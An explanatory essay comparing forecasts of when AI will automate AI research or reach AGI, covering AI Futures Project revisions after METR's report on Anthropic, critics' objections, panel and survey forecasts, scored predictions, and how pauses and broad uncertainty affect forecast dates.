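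By April 2026 the forecasts had reversed direction, and the dates were getting earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, mostly to do with METR's time horizons. METR had released its new test suite, and new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

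The August changes were smaller and came mainly from the new methods based on coding speed-up and revenue. Lifland moved his own date later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. Lifland and colleagues also published ranges, which are more informative than the medians. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

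The team also compares actual progress with the scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the team raised this to about 75% in a July note. By August the estimate was 70–90%, depending on the measures and how the team averaged them. The team converts a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's time to an event by that pace. An event predicted for 20 months after publication, around the start of 2027, would arrive after 31 months (late 2027) at a 65% pace and after 27 months (mid-2027) at 75%.

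An average like this can hide the most important measure. In the February grading, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, while benchmark scores and data centres were much closer to schedule. In November the team concluded from METR's report that this boost was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal must come from how hard the boost is to measure, since nobody thinks the models improved that much in nine months.

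### The November 2026 update

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings about Anthropic into an estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows progress, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They reached the first date in several ways:

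| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Rising gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Employees' self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

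The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. The earliest date is the least secure because it comes from the few simulations with a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model. It moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

Keeping only those simulations treats 1.7 as an exact measurement. Suppose a forecaster had expected a speed-up of 1.2, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7, and then received an estimate of 1.7 with the same uncertainty as METR's range of 1.3 to 3. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and METR's range covers 80% of the probability, the combined estimate is only about 1.3. To accept 1.7, the forecaster has to give the old expectation almost no weight, and will then struggle to justify trusting the rest of the model that produced it.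 Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but had changed his mind by the time he wrote *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He objects that a Superhuman AI Researcher might still have trouble becoming good at everything else, because data from other fields could be slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that step, so it gives people who already expected a bottleneck there no reason to change their view.

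He also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. A model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research implies that doubling the usual growth rate of Anthropic's experimental compute would alone have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli then tests the productivity claims by asking what researchers would give up for AI. By his calculation, a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast with AI would rather lose 98% of those researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than lose the AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies that they work only about 1.3 times as fast with it.

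This is a clever check, but the two numbers measure different things. OpenAI's question measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful research assistant, rather than the gain over working without AI. The question also concerns a different company. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be above 1.3 but far below seven.

Others made smaller revisions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

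### Panels, forecasting sites and surveys

Larger groups give much later dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, but only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. They stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

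The institute now runs LEAP, a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and strong forecasters. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If most of the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

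The "if" makes these dates look earlier than they are. Someone who accepted both of the experts' median estimates would give AGI only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier one requires a "weakly general" system that can, among other things, pass a text-based Turing test and explore an old video game. The harder one adds robotics tasks, including assembling a model car. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and asks them when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

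| Group | Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | October 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
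| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

Small changes in wording can change forecasts more than years of new evidence. In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116. The dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks. A gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view of either date.

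### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, but shorter forecasts have come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by the LEAP panel, AI researchers, company leaders and himself:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
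| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

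The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, and the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the listed problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, though mathematicians may take years to confirm the solution. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

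Todd says two mistakes made him underestimate how fast AI would improve. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older trend. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, which led him to expect low scores to climb more slowly than they did. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

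Superforecasters did worst among the professionals he scored, and experts' forecasts were also too slow. But on the resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, which covered several kinds of catastrophic risk, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate. Both were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than simple algorithms.

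Company leaders erred in the other direction. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. *AI 2027* was also too fast in several places. It predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026, which hadn't happened, and that the leading American company would have better security than AI Futures Project thinks any company has achieved. But its forecast of $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 was much too low. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

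Over longer periods, it is easy to find forecasts that were too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, a forecast that is still unresolved.

The resolved questions are mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where progress has been fastest. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. If a forecaster underestimated progress on FrontierMath, that is a reason to distrust their late date for automated research, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will transform the economy.

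### Why the dates disagree

Much of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2050 comes from their using different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do AI research, while LEAP's AGI has to beat most professionals in every desk job, including those with little training data. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2045, although Lifland and his co-authors would think that interval far too long.

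The forecasts also assume different things. LEAP's years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the AI Futures dates assume that nobody slows its development. Metaculus makes no such assumption, so its forecasters must allow for wars, recessions and regulation.

Forecasters also saw different evidence. The LEAP survey closed six months before METR's report on Anthropic. A year earlier, expectations had changed even faster. Wiblin (2026) describes how the expected arrival of transformative AI moved much closer after the first reasoning models, then moved further away than before in the second half of 2025. After GPT-5 came out that August, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected from a 170-day doubling time that AI was four years from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. At METR's later figure of 131 days, that would take about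 three years.

The remaining disagreement is about forecasters' models, and new data on current systems may not settle it. Tadepalli and the AI Futures team read the same METR report within weeks of each other but still disagree, mainly about how much of the speed-up AI caused and whether automated AI research leads quickly to expertise in everything else.

### What a deliberate slowdown does to a date

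Until August 2026 the AI Futures team hadn't settled whether its forecast dates allowed for a slowdown. Its published explanations implied that they did, but AI Futures Project admits that the authors had hardly thought about it and that some had assumed the opposite. Since then the team has given dates for a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes, and sees a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent that. The unconditional probability is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. Allowing for a pause moves the forecaster's median date beyond 2027, even though their view of the technology is unchanged. Someone who thinks a pause is more likely will give a later date still, so an unconditional forecast is partly a forecast of what governments and companies will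 do.

A forecast can also affect whether AI development slows down. Lifland and colleagues use their 2027 date to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, the date will pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and critics may count that as a failed prediction. But the forecast would be untestable, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the pause. Smaller measures, such as Anthropic's two-month postponement of its next training run, will leave room to argue about whether a slowdown was "substantial".

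### Broad timelines and large revisions

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree, and each would need a strong reason to think the others are wrong. Many are also unsure of their own forecasts. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at the level of top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

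Ord's median forecast is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Because the range of dates is so wide, he thinks governments should prepare for an early arrival even if it is unlikely, but that slower projects still make sense. He gives only about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book or a new research field that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

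The disagreement he relies on is real, but it supports a wide range more clearly than it supports his particular range. If the LEAP panel and the AI Futures team are forecasting different milestones, averaging their dates overstates the uncertainty about either milestone. People who have seen evidence from inside the companies can also justify a narrower range. Most forecasters haven't seen it, and the public version of METR's report contains only part of it.

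New evidence should change a forecast, so frequent revisions alone don't show that a forecaster was overconfident. A rough test is to compare the size of the revisions with what correct updating would produce. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and updates correctly until the outcome is known, the changes can't be predictable, and their squares should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). Starting from 50%, the expected total is 0.25. A forecaster who falls to 20% and then rises to 60% has already reached that total before learning the outcome. One such path could be chance, but a regular pattern of them would mean the forecaster was overreacting.

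Lifland's August forecast put the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 above 10%, perhaps at 20%. In November he expected the harder Superhuman AI Researcher by then, so his probability for the coder must have passed 50%. If it rose from 20% to 55%, the squared change is 0.12, while all the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 20% should add up to 0.16 on average. That is a lot of movement for three months, but it isn't absurd if METR's report was the most informative evidence he was likely to get.

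His medians make the record look worse than this, because a slight shift in a flat distribution can move its median by years. His intervals have held up better. An Automated Coder arriving in the second half of 2027 would still be within the range he gave in August, though near its early end.

Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who made a major revision after METR's report must have been wrong before it, because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He has a point, but the companies also had commercial reasons to make such claims, and METR's own staff had not expected a large acceleration. Some revision was therefore reasonable once the report independently confirmed what the companies had said.

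The reasons the team changed its dates are more worrying than the size of the changes. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, largely because it expected less help from AI before full automation. Eleven months later it moved them earlier because AI seemed to be giving far more help than it had expected. Both revisions came from new estimates of the same poorly measured quantity, and the team had given a probability of less than 4% to the value it now accepts. That looks like overconfidence in one part of the model, and Tadepalli's objections concern the same quantity. If better data on Anthropic's experiments show that chips explain more of the acceleration, the dates should move later again.
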